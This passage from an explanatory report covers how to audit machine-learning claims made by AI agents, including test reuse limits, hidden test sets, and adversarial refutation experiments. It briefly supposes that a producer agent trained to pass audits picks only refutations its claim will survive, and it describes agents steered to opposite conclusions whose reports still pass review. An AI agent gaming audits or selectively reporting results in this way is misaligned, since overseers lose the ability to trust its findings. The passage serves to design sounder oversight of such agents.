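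The usual remedy is to keep some tests hidden or to change them regularly. Hidden tests are expensive because nobody can use the data for development, and they wear out, since every verdict reveals something about them. Sun and colleagues give a formula for the smallest true improvement that REUSE can reliably detect:

smallest gain ≈ √(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n)

If a test has 2,000 items and the two methods get different results on 10% of them, the smallest detectable gain is about 2.7 points in the first round. By round 50, after two accepted changes, it is about 5.2 points. Detecting a 2.7-point gain at that stage would take almost four times as many items.

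Changing the tests avoids this but requires new data. For the invented claim, most of the work would be collecting and labelling new photographs, since scoring saved models on them would take little compute. The auditor would also have to score the old loss on each new set.

Keeping the test secret also conflicts with the producer's right of reply. An agent cannot answer an accusation without seeing the evidence, but the evidence may reveal the hidden test. One solution is to disclose the test items involved and then stop using them, though every disputed verdict would then use up test items.

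### Experiments designed to refute a claim

Many of these further checks look for a result that would prove the claim wrong. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that this should be standard for scientific work by agents. They note that tests eliminate versions of a program that don't work, whereas each new analysis of a fixed dataset can add another plausible story. Agents can run such analyses with almost no effort, so they can produce publishable findings faster than anyone can check them. But agents can also attempt refutations just as easily, and Fa and Culjak conclude that a result is incomplete without the best attempt to prove it wrong.

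In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One had to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find none. The first reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression scale for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported no significant link. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% interval, which runs from −0.050 to +0.060 in the same units, includes the first agent's estimate.

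In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas often drew opposing conclusions from the same data in four fields. Even so, 86% of their reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts. A reviewer reading one report could not see the other analyses the agent might have chosen. The researchers propose having many agents analyse the same data and recording the whole range of results.

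Machine-learning claims are easier to audit than the observational research that Fa and Culjak have in mind, because an auditor can usually run a new experiment. Fa and Culjak mention POPPER, a system in which agents design a series of tests to refute a hypothesis, but it has so far worked only with existing data. Machine learning also has automatic tests, as software development does, though a benchmark with a faulty grader can eliminate the better method.

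Experiments designed to refute a claim would help most with contamination, fading gains and wrong explanations, because in each case the auditor can name a rival explanation and find a setting where the two explanations predict different results. They would also help with repeated search, provided the auditor has new test data. To catch shared flaws, someone must first read the task and the scoring code closely enough to suspect a problem. Otherwise, more experiments with the same faulty grader will keep confirming the claim.

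Attempted refutations would help less with the remaining kinds of illusory gain. A search for an unknown baseline can refute a claim by finding one, but it can never show that none exists. The decisive experiment may be impossible if the model is no longer available or the run is too large. And a producer trained to pass audits may, if it chooses which refutations to attempt, pick those it expects its claim to survive. An independent auditor should therefore choose at least some of the refutations and keep its choice secret until the producer has submitted its claim.

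Each extra attempt at refutation is another chance to reject a true claim by accident. POPPER controls this kind of error across its series of tests. An auditor that adds tests until one fails would need a similar control, or it would eventually reject almost every claim.
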